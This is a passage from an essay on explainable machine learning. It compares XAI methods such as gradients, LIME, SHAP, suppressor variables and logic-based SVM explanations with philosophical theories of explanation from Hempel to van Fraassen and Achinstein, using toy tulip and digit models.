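| Fact | In the tulip model | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and constant | w = (1, 0), b = −2 | Which inputs does the model use, and how? | Why did training lead to these values? |
| Support vectors | (3, 1) and (1, 1) | Which training examples fix the boundary? | Are those examples typical? |
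| Cost value | 1.5 | How wrong is the model on this example? | What made it wrong? |
| Gradient of the cost | (−1, 0) | Which small change to the input would reduce the error? | What would a large change do? |
| One prediction | −1 for (1.5, 9) | Which class does the model give this input? | Why this class? |
| Behaviour on new data | unknown without a test | How often will the model be right in use? | Why does it fail where it fails? |

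Behaviour on new data is the only one of these that nobody can read from the model file. The file determines the output for every possible bulb, but not which bulbs people will plant or whether they will flower. The tulip model had zero cost on all four training examples but was wrong about the first new one.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, would stop asking whether something is an explanation and ask only which specific questions it can answer. They compare the output of XAI methods to statistics such as the mean. A mean reduces a large dataset to one number, and a gradient or a set of SHAP scores reduces a complicated function to a few numbers. These outputs are descriptions in the sense used here, because they summarize the function whether or not anyone finds the result useful. In the paper's usage, which differs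 from the Handbook's, such a statistic has an "interpretation" only if it clearly captures an idea that people already have.

The closest input that would get a different prediction passes this test, because it shows what would have had to be different. For the bulb, that is slightly more than two months of cold. Bordt and colleagues think most feature attribution fails the test. The methods are all meant to measure how important a feature is, but they often give very different scores for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

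Bordt and colleagues also doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as "understanding". This is a serious problem for the Handbook's revised definition, which doesn't specify what has to be understood. A specific question would fix that, since one can then check whether the answer is correct, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone understands the answer. Their example is the p-value, which has an exact meaning but which scientists still regularly misread as the probability that a hypothesis is true.

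### The same weights with different meanings

In the tulip model, a weight of zero means that the model ignores depth. It is tempting to turn this around and read a large weight as a sign that the input is informative about the answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that this can be completely wrong. Suppose a model has to predict y, and x₂ is noise that has nothing to do with y. The other input is a reading that the noise has distorted, x₁ = y − x₂. The best linear model is then:

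f(x) = x₁ + x₂ = y

The model is always right, and it gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, although x₂ alone doesn't help predict y. The model needs x₂ only to cancel the noise in x₁. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model has to use a patient's age to judge whether her reading is unusual. A doctor who saw the large weight on age could easily conclude that age itself is related to the disease.

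With other data, the doctor's interpretation of the same weights could be right. If the two inputs were independent signs of a disease, a model with the weights (1, 1) would be adding up the evidence. Someone who knows the exact weights still can't tell these cases apart without knowing how the inputs are related. Even linear models, which many people consider inherently understandable, have this problem.

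Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, LIME and SHAP also give suppressors nonzero scores. The usual check of removing a feature doesn't expose the problem, because without x₂ the model can no longer cancel the noise and its predictions get worse. The scores seem right as answers to the question "Does the model use this input?", since the formula contains x₂, but they don't show what the model uses it for. If a hiring model has a nonzero weight on sex, a regulator would want to know whether the model uses sex to predict how well people will work or to remove the effect of sex from some other input.

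Haufe and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to call a list of scores an explanation unless the scores have a well-defined meaning. This reverses the Handbook's order, in which the explanation comes first and its meaning second. The suppressor example supports Haufe and colleagues, because until someone has defined what the weights mean, a reader is about as likely to learn something false from them as something true.

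### Gradients for twos and eights

One early attempt to explain classifications with gradients involved an SVM. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues observed in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) that most methods of the time showed which inputs mattered across a whole dataset, whereas people often wanted to know about a single case. They proposed the *explanation vector*, which is the gradient of the probability that an input belongs to a given class, taken with respect to that input.

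Baehrens and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained an SVM on 100 images to tell twos from eights, and it misclassified 5% of 100 test images. Unlike the tulip model, this SVM had a curved boundary, so the gradient differed from image to image. The SVM also didn't produce probabilities, so they built a substitute that estimates each class's probability from the labels the SVM gives to the training images, with the closest images counting most. The substitute disagreed with the SVM on 2% of the test images.

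The explanation vector for an image is a list of 256 numbers. Baehrens and colleagues drew it as a picture beside several copies of the digit, each changed a little further in the direction of the other class. In the clearest cases, the picture for a two showed the strokes it needed to become an eight, and adding them turned it into one. Readers can follow such a row of digits without knowing what a gradient is. One training image labelled "two" was actually a dash included by mistake, and even for that image the picture showed what to add and what to remove.

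Many eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay deep among the other eights, and the pictures for the test images were less clear. Baehrens and colleagues judged by eye that the pictures explain the SVM's decisions. The gradient is strictly that of the substitute, not of the SVM itself, and they note that two classifiers that agree on the label of every image will get exactly the same explanation vectors, however different they are inside. The method can therefore show how to change a prediction, but not how the SVM arrived at it.

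They also describe a case in which the gradient is correct but misleading. Three clusters of points lie in a row from left to right, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in the other, so only the horizontal position matters. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class peaks, so the slope is zero in every direction and the explanation vector is (0, 0). A reader might conclude that neither input matters, a mistake that Bordt and colleagues list among the common misreadings of attribution scores. Second derivatives show that the horizontal position does matter, though moving either way would have the same effect. Similarly, in the tulip model, the hinge loss and its gradient are both zero for a bulb that has had five months of cold and flowered, although cold is the only thing the model uses.

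Baehrens and colleagues also used explanation vectors to rank 142 molecular substructures. They trained a different kind of model, which produces probabilities directly, to predict which of 6,512 chemical compounds cause mutations, and then ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Nine of ten substructures that chemists knew to promote mutations came near the top, and five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138. Substructures called epoxides generally raised the predicted risk, but they lowered it very slightly in almost all the steroids that contained one. This matches a 1983 report by chemists that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides.

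The aim here was to learn about chemistry, so agreement with known chemistry is a good test. For the digits, where the aim was to understand a particular SVM, a sensible-looking picture is much weaker evidence. A high gradient for a substructure that chemists don't yet know about would still need to be tested by experiment, because the substructure could be a suppressor.

### Which features are enough for a decision

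The size of a weight can mislead in another way, even when the only question is why the model made one particular prediction. Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, give this example, in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

f(x) = −0.8x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.05

Going by the weights, x₂ matters more. The model classifies the input (0.0526, 0.3) as +1. With x₁ fixed at 0.0526, the first and last terms come to about 0.008, and x₂ can only add to that, so the prediction is +1 whatever x₂ is. If x₂ is fixed at 0.3 instead, raising x₁ to 1 brings the total down to −0.15 and changes the prediction. So for this input, only the value of x₁ is enough on its own to guarantee the prediction.

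Rocha Filho and colleagues accordingly define an explanation as a set of actual input values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take within their ranges, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. To find one, their program starts with all the values fixed and frees one input at a time. It uses linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear conditions, to check whether any allowed combination of the free inputs would change the prediction. If none would, the input stays free. Otherwise, the program restores its value. For the misjudged tulip bulb, the resulting explanation is "1.5 months of cold".

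The classifiers can also reject a case that lies too close to the boundary and pass it to a specialist. The program explains these rejections in the same way, which seems useful because the specialist can see which values made the case doubtful.

Rocha Filho and colleagues compared their program on six datasets with Anchors, which also looks for sufficient conditions but does so by testing inputs near the original, so its results aren't guaranteed. Their program was up to 286 times faster. On a dataset of 150 iris flowers, where the task was to separate one species from two others, petal length was part of the explanation for every flower and sepal length for only one. The weights would have been misleading for that flower too, because its explanation included sepal length but not sepal width, which has the larger weight.

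The guarantee depends on the ranges. If x₂ in the small example could be as low as −0.1, x₁ would no longer be enough. The program also considers every combination of values within the ranges, even those that never occur in reality, so it may keep a value that makes no practical difference. A shorter set may exist even when no value can be removed from the current one. For example, let f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5, with inputs between 0 and 1, and consider the input (1, 1, 1). The value of x₁ is enough by itself. But if the program frees x₁ first, it has to keep x₂ and x₃. Both answers are correct, and the one a person sees depends on the order in which the program checks the inputs.

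This definition mentions neither a reader nor a purpose, so whether something is an explanation is a mathematical question. Rocha Filho and colleagues prefer short explanations because people seem to find them easier to interpret, but their method can't always produce them. On a dataset of sonar signals with 60 inputs, explanations contained an average of 50 to 56 values, depending on the class. Each has the same guarantee as "1.5 months of cold". But under the Handbook's revised definition, most would probably still be descriptions, because a person who can't make sense of 60 numbers is unlikely to understand 50 much better.

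## What philosophers say separates explanation from description

Philosophers of science tried to distinguish explanation from description long before the Handbook, but most didn't base the distinction on what a reader understands.

Philosophers start from the premise that an account can be true and well supported and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook. An entry that correctly describes the male as having black feathers and an orange beak helps a reader recognise the bird, but it doesn't explain how the species came to look or behave as it does. Such an entry is "merely descriptive" under the main theories of explanation, but they differ on what it lacks.

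Philosophers meant these theories to cover explanations of why things happen, not explanations of what a word means or how to bake a pie.

### Derivation from laws

In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from true statements, including at least one law of nature that the deduction requires. For example, we can explain why a gas expanded by deducing it from the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure and the fact that someone heated this gas under those conditions. Anyone who knew the law and the circumstances would have expected the gas to expand, and for Hempel that is the sense in which an explanation lets people understand why something happened.

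Not every true generalisation explains its instances. In Hempel's example, even if all members of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 were bald, that wouldn't explain why one of them was bald. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to tell laws from accidental generalisations like this one, and no later proposal has won general acceptance.

The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. If the pole has height h and the sun stands at angle θ above the horizon, the length s of the shadow follows from the fact that light travels in straight lines:

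s = h / tan θ

The same law also gives the pole's height from the length of its shadow, h = s tan θ. Both deductions meet Hempel's conditions, but the length of the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height.

The tulip model has the same problem. One can deduce its output for the misjudged bulb from the formula and the bulb's 1.5 months of cold. One can also deduce the 1.5 months from the formula and the output, but the output isn't the reason the bulb spent that long in the cold.

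A deduction can also contain something irrelevant. The philosopher Wesley Salmon's example is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so it follows that he won't, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Similarly, the tulip model predicts "no flower" for every bulb that has had less than two months of cold and lies 9 cm deep. This generalization is true and implies the prediction for the misjudged bulb, but it wrongly suggests that depth affected the prediction.

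Erasmus and colleagues argue that a network's configuration can serve as the law in the kind of explanation Hempel described. But Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that a network is an instance of a law.

### Causes and common patterns

Many philosophers concluded that an explanation has to give causes. A pole causes its shadow, so deducing the shadow's length from the pole's height explains the length, but deducing the height from the length doesn't explain the height.

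Salmon first tried to capture this with statistics. In his early theory, an explanation lists the factors that change the probability of an outcome. Birth control pills change a woman's chance of becoming pregnant but not a man's, so they are relevant only in her case. The outcome doesn't have to be likely. If penicillin gives a patient a 20% chance of a quick recovery, the treatment and the probabilities can still explain why she recovered quickly. But different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics. If A causes B and B causes C, the three can have the same statistical relationships as when B causes both A and C.

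Salmon later proposed that an explanation traces the physical processes that lead to an event. A scuffed baseball keeps its scuff as it flies, so its flight is a causal process. A moving shadow isn't one, because a change to its shape at one point doesn't last unless someone keeps making it. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in 1995 that tracing a process doesn't show which of its properties matter to the outcome. A billiard ball carries both momentum and a chalk mark into a collision, but only the momentum affects what happens next.

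More detail doesn't necessarily turn a description into an explanation. Suppose someone could follow every molecule of a gas as it spreads into a larger container. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even this record would omit the important fact that the molecules could have taken a great many other paths and produced the same final pressure.

James Woodward, another philosopher of science, links explanation to information that people can use to manipulate and control things. Making the pole taller would lengthen the shadow, but waiting until evening for a longer shadow wouldn't make the pole taller. For the tulip model, the useful information is that more cold would have changed the prediction and a different depth wouldn't have.

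Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher instead thought that science explains by unifying. In Kitcher's version, scientists derive as many facts as they can from as few patterns of argument as possible. People already account for the size of flagpoles, mountains and stars by how they formed and what happened to them afterwards. Adding a second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would give no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would lose many, because plenty of things cast no usable shadow. This is a neat answer to the flagpole problem, but Eric Barnes found a case it doesn't fit. Newton's mechanics lets astronomers calculate the planets' present positions from their future ones as easily as the other way round. The two patterns unify equally well, yet hardly anyone thinks the future positions explain the present ones.

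Unification seems to capture why it was useful to describe the six-weight network as measuring how far apart its inputs are. A table of its outputs for a million pairs of inputs would be just as true, but that one-sentence description covers every pair.

### Answers to why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, denies that explanations contain any special kind of information. Someone who explains a rise in oil prices gives the same facts about suppliers and consumers that she would give to describe them. These facts become an explanation because they answer a why-question, which van Fraassen compares to the way a woman is a daughter only in relation to someone else.

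A why-question, on this theory, has three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the *topic*, the fact someone is asking about. X is the *contrast class*, the topic plus the alternatives she has in mind. R is the *relevance relation*, which specifies the sort of reason she wants. An answer has the form "P, rather than the other members of X, because A", where A is true and is a reason of the sort R specifies.

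An engineer who asks why the digit network classified a 9 as a 4 may want to know why it answered 4 rather than 9, or why it got this 9 wrong when it got another one right. The open loop at the top of the 9 may answer the first question, but it won't answer the second if the other 9 has an open loop too. She may also want an answer about the strokes in the image, the training images or the weights, each of which involves a different relevance relation. The wording of a question doesn't always settle which question a person means. Faye (2019), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, gives the example "Why do birds migrate to Africa?", which can be about why birds make the journey or why they go to Africa in particular, depending on which word the speaker stresses.

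Some questions should be corrected rather than answered because they assume something false. For example, "Why does the tulip model favour deeply planted bulbs?" assumes that the model uses depth, which it ignores. An attribution method doesn't check such assumptions and returns scores anyway.

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. In one of his examples, a university admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men, so "because she is a woman" seems to explain why it rejected Janet. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Once one knows that Janet applied to the history department, her sex makes no further difference to her chances.

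He also retells the flagpole problem as a story about a tower. The tower's shadow spoils tea on a terrace, and the tower's owner explains the shadow's length by the tower's height. A housemaid later says that the owner killed a woman he loved and built the tower so high because he had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. In her account, the shadow seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the owner's wish for a long shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. That seems right, and it means the story doesn't show that causes and effects can switch roles when the context changes.

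Kitcher and Salmon raised the more serious objection that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and takes "astral influence" as the relevance relation. A true statement about the positions of the planets would then be an explanation. More generally, for any two true statements there would be some context in which the first explains the second.

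Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, answer that this misreads van Fraassen, who wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". On his account, accepted science first rules out astrology, and the questioner's interests then select from what remains. Kitcher and Salmon had anticipated this answer, arguing that if van Fraassen limits relevance, he has to admit that theories have some objective virtue beyond fitting what people can observe, which is all he requires of them. Lloyd and Anderson see no such problem, because people can find out which relations are objective only by consulting their best theories.

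This defence works for Kennedy's death because astronomy and medicine are well established. It helps less with neural networks, where researchers often disagree about which relations are relevant. They have been disputing whether an attention weight is a reason for a network's output, so no accepted science can yet settle the question. Kitcher and Salmon's worry is therefore more pressing in XAI than in the sciences they were writing about.

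### Explaining as an act

Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory is about the act of explaining. Sovrano and Vitali (2021) quote his definition in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*. By this definition, a person explains when she says something intending to make a question's subject understandable, by letting her listener know that what she says is a correct answer. The question doesn't have to begin with "why".

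Achinstein treats explaining as what philosophers of language call an *illocutionary act*, an act that depends on what the speaker means to do by speaking. Promising is another example, since someone who promises to repay a loan and then forgets has still made a promise. Similarly, on this view, someone who tries to explain but leaves her listener confused has still explained. Achinstein also stresses that a correct answer doesn't always produce understanding.

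An explanation can leave out what the listener already knows. The baker's "your yeast was dead" is enough for a woman who knows that yeast makes dough rise, but a small child would also need to be told what yeast does.

Achinstein's theory is hard to apply to software, which presumably has no intention of making anyone understand. Sovrano and Vitali replace the intention with answering questions the user probably has but hasn't asked, such as how something works or what it is for. A program can do this, but the change gives up the feature that distinguished Achinstein's theory from the others. One could instead look to the developer's intention, though the developer may never have thought about the particular user or prediction.

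*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), also by Sovrano and Vitali, sorts theories by whether an explanation depends on what someone says, what she intends, or what effect she has on her listener. Hempel, Salmon and van Fraassen belong to the first group and Achinstein to the second. The third includes a theory from cognitive science that explanations repair faults in a person's mental model. The Handbook's phrase "facilitates the understanding" also describes an effect, so it belongs in the third group too.

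| Theory | What it adds to a true description | Can an account explain if nobody ever reads it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hempel and Oppenheim | deduction from a law | yes |
| Salmon's later theory | the causal processes behind an event | yes |
| Friedman and Kitcher | a pattern that covers many facts | yes |
| Van Fraassen | relevance to a why-question in a context | yes, as an answer to that question |
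| Achinstein | the intention to make something understandable | yes, if its author meant it to |
| The Handbook | easier understanding for a person | apparently not |

### A correct explanation that nobody can follow

General relativity explains why starlight bends as it passes the sun. A physicist may find the equations illuminating, while most people can't read them. For Hempel and Salmon, the explanation is equally correct for both audiences, and how well it suits either one is a separate matter. Faye quotes Hempel as wanting a concept of explanation that, like the concept of mathematical proof, doesn't depend on who is asking.

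The Handbook, by Palacio and colleagues, appears to say the opposite. It states that when only machines use the output, the process is part of a verification system rather than an explanation. The same heatmap could then be part of an explanation when a developer studies it and part of a verification system when only a program checks it.

This is less strange than it sounds, because the Handbook uses "explanation" for a process, while Hempel compares explanation to a finished product. We naturally say that a teacher hasn't explained fractions to a class if no one followed her, but also that the textbook on her desk contains a good explanation of them. People who use XAI usually want to know about the product, however, and the Handbook doesn't say what an explanans must be like before anyone has looked at it.

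In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that an AI system is explainable when it comes with an explanation that "puts stakeholders in a position to understand" a decision. A clear letter to a rejected loan applicant meets this condition even if she never opens it, but a printout of 26,506 parameters doesn't, even if its author sincerely hoped to help. The condition therefore requires more than a good intention, but it doesn't require that anyone actually understand the decision. This seems the best way to read the Handbook's "facilitates".

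Even a theory of explanation designed to be objective may have to assume a possible reader. The philosopher Peter Railton imagined an *ideal explanatory text* that contains everything relevant to why something happened. Lloyd and Anderson report that he considered a statement explanatory to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about what this text contains. But he measured that reduction for a reader who knows the language and concepts of both the statement and the text. For general relativity that reader is a physicist, but for a rejected loan application it has to be the applicant. Anyone who applies Fleisher's condition therefore has to say who the audience is.

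### Glossaries, diagrams and guidebooks

The Handbook's definition is also very broad. The bird guidebook is the standard example of something that doesn't explain, but it meets the definition because it states facts about birds in a way that helps people understand which bird they have seen and how it differs from similar ones.

A glossary also helps people understand. A reader who learns that a hinge loss above 1 means an example is on the wrong side of the boundary can make sense of the tulip model's loss of 1.5, but she still doesn't know what made the model wrong. A diagram of the digit network's layers would show her how the parts connect, but not why the network misread the 9. Even the backward deduction about the flagpole meets this standard, because the shadow and the angle of the sun help a person understand how tall the pole is.

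Palacio and colleagues could reply that all of these explain something. The glossary explains what a number means, and the diagram explains how the network is arranged. English allows this use of the word, and they deliberately left causes out of their definition. But under that definition, making a gradient easy to read could count as an explanation even when the user had asked why her photograph got the wrong label.

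Adding van Fraassen's question to the definition would remove most of these cases. The glossary would explain what 1.5 means but not why the model was wrong. However, a description would then have to answer the question correctly as well as help someone understand, and the rule for what counts as a correct answer would have to come from somewhere else, such as a theory of causes.

### The feeling of understanding

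If an explanation has to help people understand, someone has to be able to tell whether it does. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that asking people whether they understand is a poor method, because the feeling of having understood is partly a product of two well-known biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once one knows how something turned out, that it was to be expected.

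Trout argues that the feeling that things have fallen into place is a poor guide to the truth. Alchemists surely had it. Galen must have been satisfied when he put melancholy down to black bile, and Ptolemy thought that the changing length of the day would make no sense unless the earth lay in the middle of the universe. The feeling can also be so comforting that people stop looking for an explanation. Trout grants that it has also accompanied good theories, such as Darwin's. It is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and only the truth or accuracy of an explanation makes the feeling a reliable sign.

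Hindsight seems especially dangerous with heatmaps. A developer usually looks at one after she has learned that the network classified the 9 as a 4, so almost any highlighted stroke can look like the obvious reason. Experts may be no safer, since *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists, too, sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is.

In a 2004 reply to Trout, the philosopher Henk de Regt accused him of dismissing understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous to knowledge, and of wanting explanations that need only accurate theories. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2022) rejects this as a fundamental misinterpretation of Trout's proposal. According to a summary of the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, de Regt holds that understanding depends on the context and on a person's skills. It isn't a feeling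 of something clicking, and it doesn't come simply from learning more facts.

The two accounts are closer than the exchange suggests. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places both among accounts that identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. They differ over whether understanding is an objective property of a person or varies with the context. On either account, a user's statement that a heatmap had made everything clear would not be enough to show that she understood the network. Better evidence would be, for instance, whether she could predict how it would classify another 9. This also helps the Handbook, because it gives "understanding" a testable meaning that doesn't rely on the feeling that Trout distrusts.

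### Whether an explanation has to be true

Hempel required every statement in an explanans to be true, and van Fraassen requires a true answer. Sovrano and Vitali disagree, because science has produced excellent explanations that turned out to be false. Ordinary usage supports their view, since people readily call Ptolemy's account of daylight a false explanation. In the Handbook, the facts must be true, but the meaning someone assigns to them need not be. But Palacio and colleagues warn that explaining from false premises can be catastrophic.

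The question matters for methods such as LIME, which describe a complicated model with a simpler one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such explanations "must be wrong" and that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. Fleisher calls a closely related complaint the *rationalization objection*. The objection is that the simple model works in a completely different way from the original and sometimes makes different predictions, so it can only provide a made-up justification.

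Fleisher replies that good scientific models have the same two faults. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it still helps people understand how gases behave. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions *idealisations*. If a false model can give genuine understanding of a gas, one may do the same for a neural network. The model doesn't need to agree perfectly with the network or calculate in a similar way.

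The six-weight network, which returns |x₁ − x₂|, shows when this defence works. Near the input (5, 2), a surrogate like LIME's would find the formula x₁ − x₂, which matches the network exactly there and implies, correctly, that raising x₁ a little raises the output. For the swapped input (2, 5), however, the formula gives −3 and the network returns 3. The surrogate therefore gives the right answer to a reader who asks what a small change would do, but misleads one who asks whether the order of the inputs matters.

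So the surrogate is harmless if someone states where it holds. A physicist using the gas law normally knows that it fails at high pressure. But a loan applicant given LIME's coefficients usually doesn't know where they stop being accurate, and a malicious developer may have made sure she can't find out. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, therefore wants to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. Like Fleisher, she points out that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

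Schuster and Boge write that the most faithful explanation would ultimately be a complete description of the model, which is too complex for people to understand. They think the right balance between faithfulness and simplicity depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer repairing a model needs more faithful information than a user who only has to decide whether to rely on one prediction. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for software that identifies fake reviews, describes the same difficulty. Explanations that stick closely to the model may seem opaque or arbitrary to users, and the stories users find helpful may have little to do with what the model did.

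Often nobody knows the right answer to check an explanation against. Schuster and Boge suggest checking whether different XAI methods agree. Because the methods may all make the same mistake, Schuster and Boge first require each one to give consistent results in comparable cases. Such agreement is useful evidence, but it can't replace knowing where a particular method fails.

### From the model to the world

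Fleisher is defending the claim that people can understand a model. Scientists often want to understand the thing that the model predicts, such as a disease, and for that even a perfectly faithful explanation isn't enough. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set out the steps as a chain:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the real phenomenon, h is the model that predicts it, and g is the explanation of the model. Reliability means the predictions of h match what happens in the world. Faithfulness means g correctly describes h. Neither requires the model to reach its predictions the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

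Suppose, in a variation on the tulip example, that only large bulbs flower, however long they spend in the cold, and that a grower always puts the large ones into cold storage first, so they stay there longest. A model that uses only months of cold could then correctly predict which bulbs will flower. "The model relies on cold" would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the model, but cold would have no effect on flowering, and keeping the small bulbs in storage for longer would produce no more flowers.

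Oh and Jin argue that greater accuracy or faithfulness can't close this gap, because neither measure accounts for how the phenomenon works. Scientists can learn more about a network from a detailed account of its inner parts, but that account has the same limit. Oh and Jin accept that explanations of models can suggest hypotheses about the world. Even then, scientists need support from outside the chain, such as an established theory or an experiment. In the tulip case, the grower could chill some small bulbs for three months and see whether they flower.

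## The case that a complete description already explains

Hempel and Salmon hold that an account can explain something even if nobody understands it. Someone who shares their view could object to the Handbook that a full printout of a network and its calculations already explains what the network does, but is very hard to follow. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher make a detailed case for this in *What is Interpretability?* (2020).

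Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity makes a network harder to understand but no less explainable. They are responding to the common beliefs that AI systems become less explainable as they become more accurate, because accuracy often takes a large and complicated network, and that people need an explanation to judge whether a system is trustworthy. Together, these beliefs imply that the more accurate a system is, the harder it is to tell whether to trust it, which is odd, since accuracy should count in its favour.

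### Deducing a diagnosis from the weights

Their example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers and was trained on 41,479 images. In clinical use, its classifications matched the experts' 90% of the time.

Suppose it classifies a mammogram as "dense". The explanation, in Hempel's sense, is a deduction that runs roughly as follows:

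1. The network has these layers, connections and weights, which turn any list of pixel values into four scores.
2. The network assigns an image to the class with the highest score.
3. This image has these pixel values.
4. Therefore, the network classifies this image as dense.

The first two premises serve as laws, and the third gives the circumstances. All three are true, and the conclusion follows from them.

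To show that the number of premises doesn't matter, Erasmus and colleagues consider a steel ball that rolls across a table because someone has brought a magnet close to it. A law L about magnets and the facts E about this table together imply the movement x. Someone could replace L with several more detailed laws that jointly imply it:

if L and E imply x, and L₁, …, Lₙ imply L, then L₁, …, Lₙ and E imply x

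The new explanation is more tiring to read, but it is still a valid deduction from laws. Hempel set no limit on the number of premises, so on his theory the mammogram network is as explainable as the two-weight tulip model.

Erasmus and colleagues make a similar argument about three other theories: Hempel's account of statistical explanation, Salmon's theory of causal processes, and the "new mechanist" theory, in which explaining a phenomenon means identifying the parts and activities that produce it, however many parts there are.

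The argument works less well for statistical explanation. Erasmus and colleagues write that a mutation in the gene BRCA1 can explain a patient's breast cancer because it makes cancer more probable, and that it couldn't explain the cancer if the probability were low. But adding facts can lower the probability. If the patient had already had preventive surgery, an account that included the surgery would make her cancer improbable, and by this standard the account would no longer explain the cancer. They reply that such an explanation is only less successful, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the mutation couldn't explain the cancer if the probability were low.

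A complete deduction can also contain a lot that is irrelevant. Erasmus and colleagues accept that adding "the salt was under a spell" to an explanation of why salt dissolved makes the explanation worse, but that it is still an explanation. They think networks don't have this problem, because the complexity of an accurate network isn't irrelevant in that way. But most of a handwritten digit's image is blank, and if the software records blank pixels as 0, the digit network multiplies thousands of its weights by zero. Those weights could have had any value without changing the network's answer for that image. The printout lists them alongside the weights that did matter and doesn't mark which are which.

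### Making an explanation easier to understand

Philosophers who think an explanation has to suit its audience would say that this deduction explains nothing to a patient. Erasmus and colleagues answer that, on most current theories, understanding something requires having an explanation of it and also meeting a further condition that depends on the person, such as grasping the explanation. If an engineer and a radiologist have the same explanation but only the engineer grasps it, the radiologist can explain something without understanding it.

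This shows that a lack of understanding doesn't prove the lack of an explanation, but it doesn't show that the Handbook is wrong. Someone can agree that all understanding requires an explanation and still hold that an account must make understanding easier to count as an explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues want people to *interpret* the explanation instead of handing patients a list of weights. They define interpreting as turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand, whereas the Handbook defines it as giving an explanation a meaning. One of Erasmus and colleagues' examples fits both definitions. An explanation mentions a variable v, and someone finds out that v stands for tissue that looks white on the mammogram and replaces v with that description.

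Another way to interpret an explanation is to narrow what it covers. For example, if a network returns the absolute value of its input, we can tell someone who cares only about positive inputs that the output equals the input. LIME and SHAP narrow the explanation to the neighbourhood of one input and also replace the network with a simpler approximation.

An approximation can also cover the whole network. A common choice is a decision tree, a series of questions about the input that ends in an answer. A tree can match a network as closely as one likes, but closely matching a useful network tends to require a very large tree, which may be no easier to follow than the network.

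Even an exact translation may not help, because a person can understand one version of something without understanding an equivalent version. For instance, one of the tulip model's two equivalent formulas is easier to read than the other.

### A theory on which complexity does matter

A published reply to Erasmus and colleagues accepts their claims about the four theories but points out that they omitted a fifth, the unificationist theory of Friedman and Kitcher. On this theory, explanation comes in degrees. A set of argument patterns explains better if it covers more kinds of facts with fewer patterns, and if those patterns strictly limit what can go into them. Newton's laws explain very well because the same few patterns give the paths of planets, the flight of a cannonball and the tides.

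The mammogram network does badly by the unificationist standard. Its patterns are strict because they accept only pixel values, but they yield conclusions only about breast images. In the reply, the information about every weight also counts as a premise, so the number of premises is enormous. The reply's conclusion is that the network is not explainable in the unificationist sense, and that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable rather than whether they are.

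The point about the number of premises is doubtful. An astronomer who uses Newton's laws must also fill in the mass and position of every planet, and nobody counts each planet as a new pattern. If the weights are likewise values to fill in, the network repeats a few patterns many times, such as multiplying, adding and applying the activation function. The narrow range of conclusions is a better reason to say that the network unifies little.

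Still, the reply shows that whether complexity ever makes something less explainable depends on the choice of theory. Erasmus and colleagues could reject unificationism, which has well-known problems, such as allowing the planets' future positions to explain their present ones. But the theories they rely on have well-known problems too.

### The record of a calculation as a proof

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the *straightforward explanation* of an output as the *computational trace*, a record of every calculation the network makes on the input. They accept this trace as a valid explanation but not a good one, which puts them between the two sides.

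The trace of the six-weight network on the input (5, 2) is short enough to give in full:

first unit: ReLU(1·5 − 1·2) = ReLU(3) = 3
second unit: ReLU(−1·5 + 1·2) = ReLU(−3) = 0
output: 1·3 + 1·0 = 3

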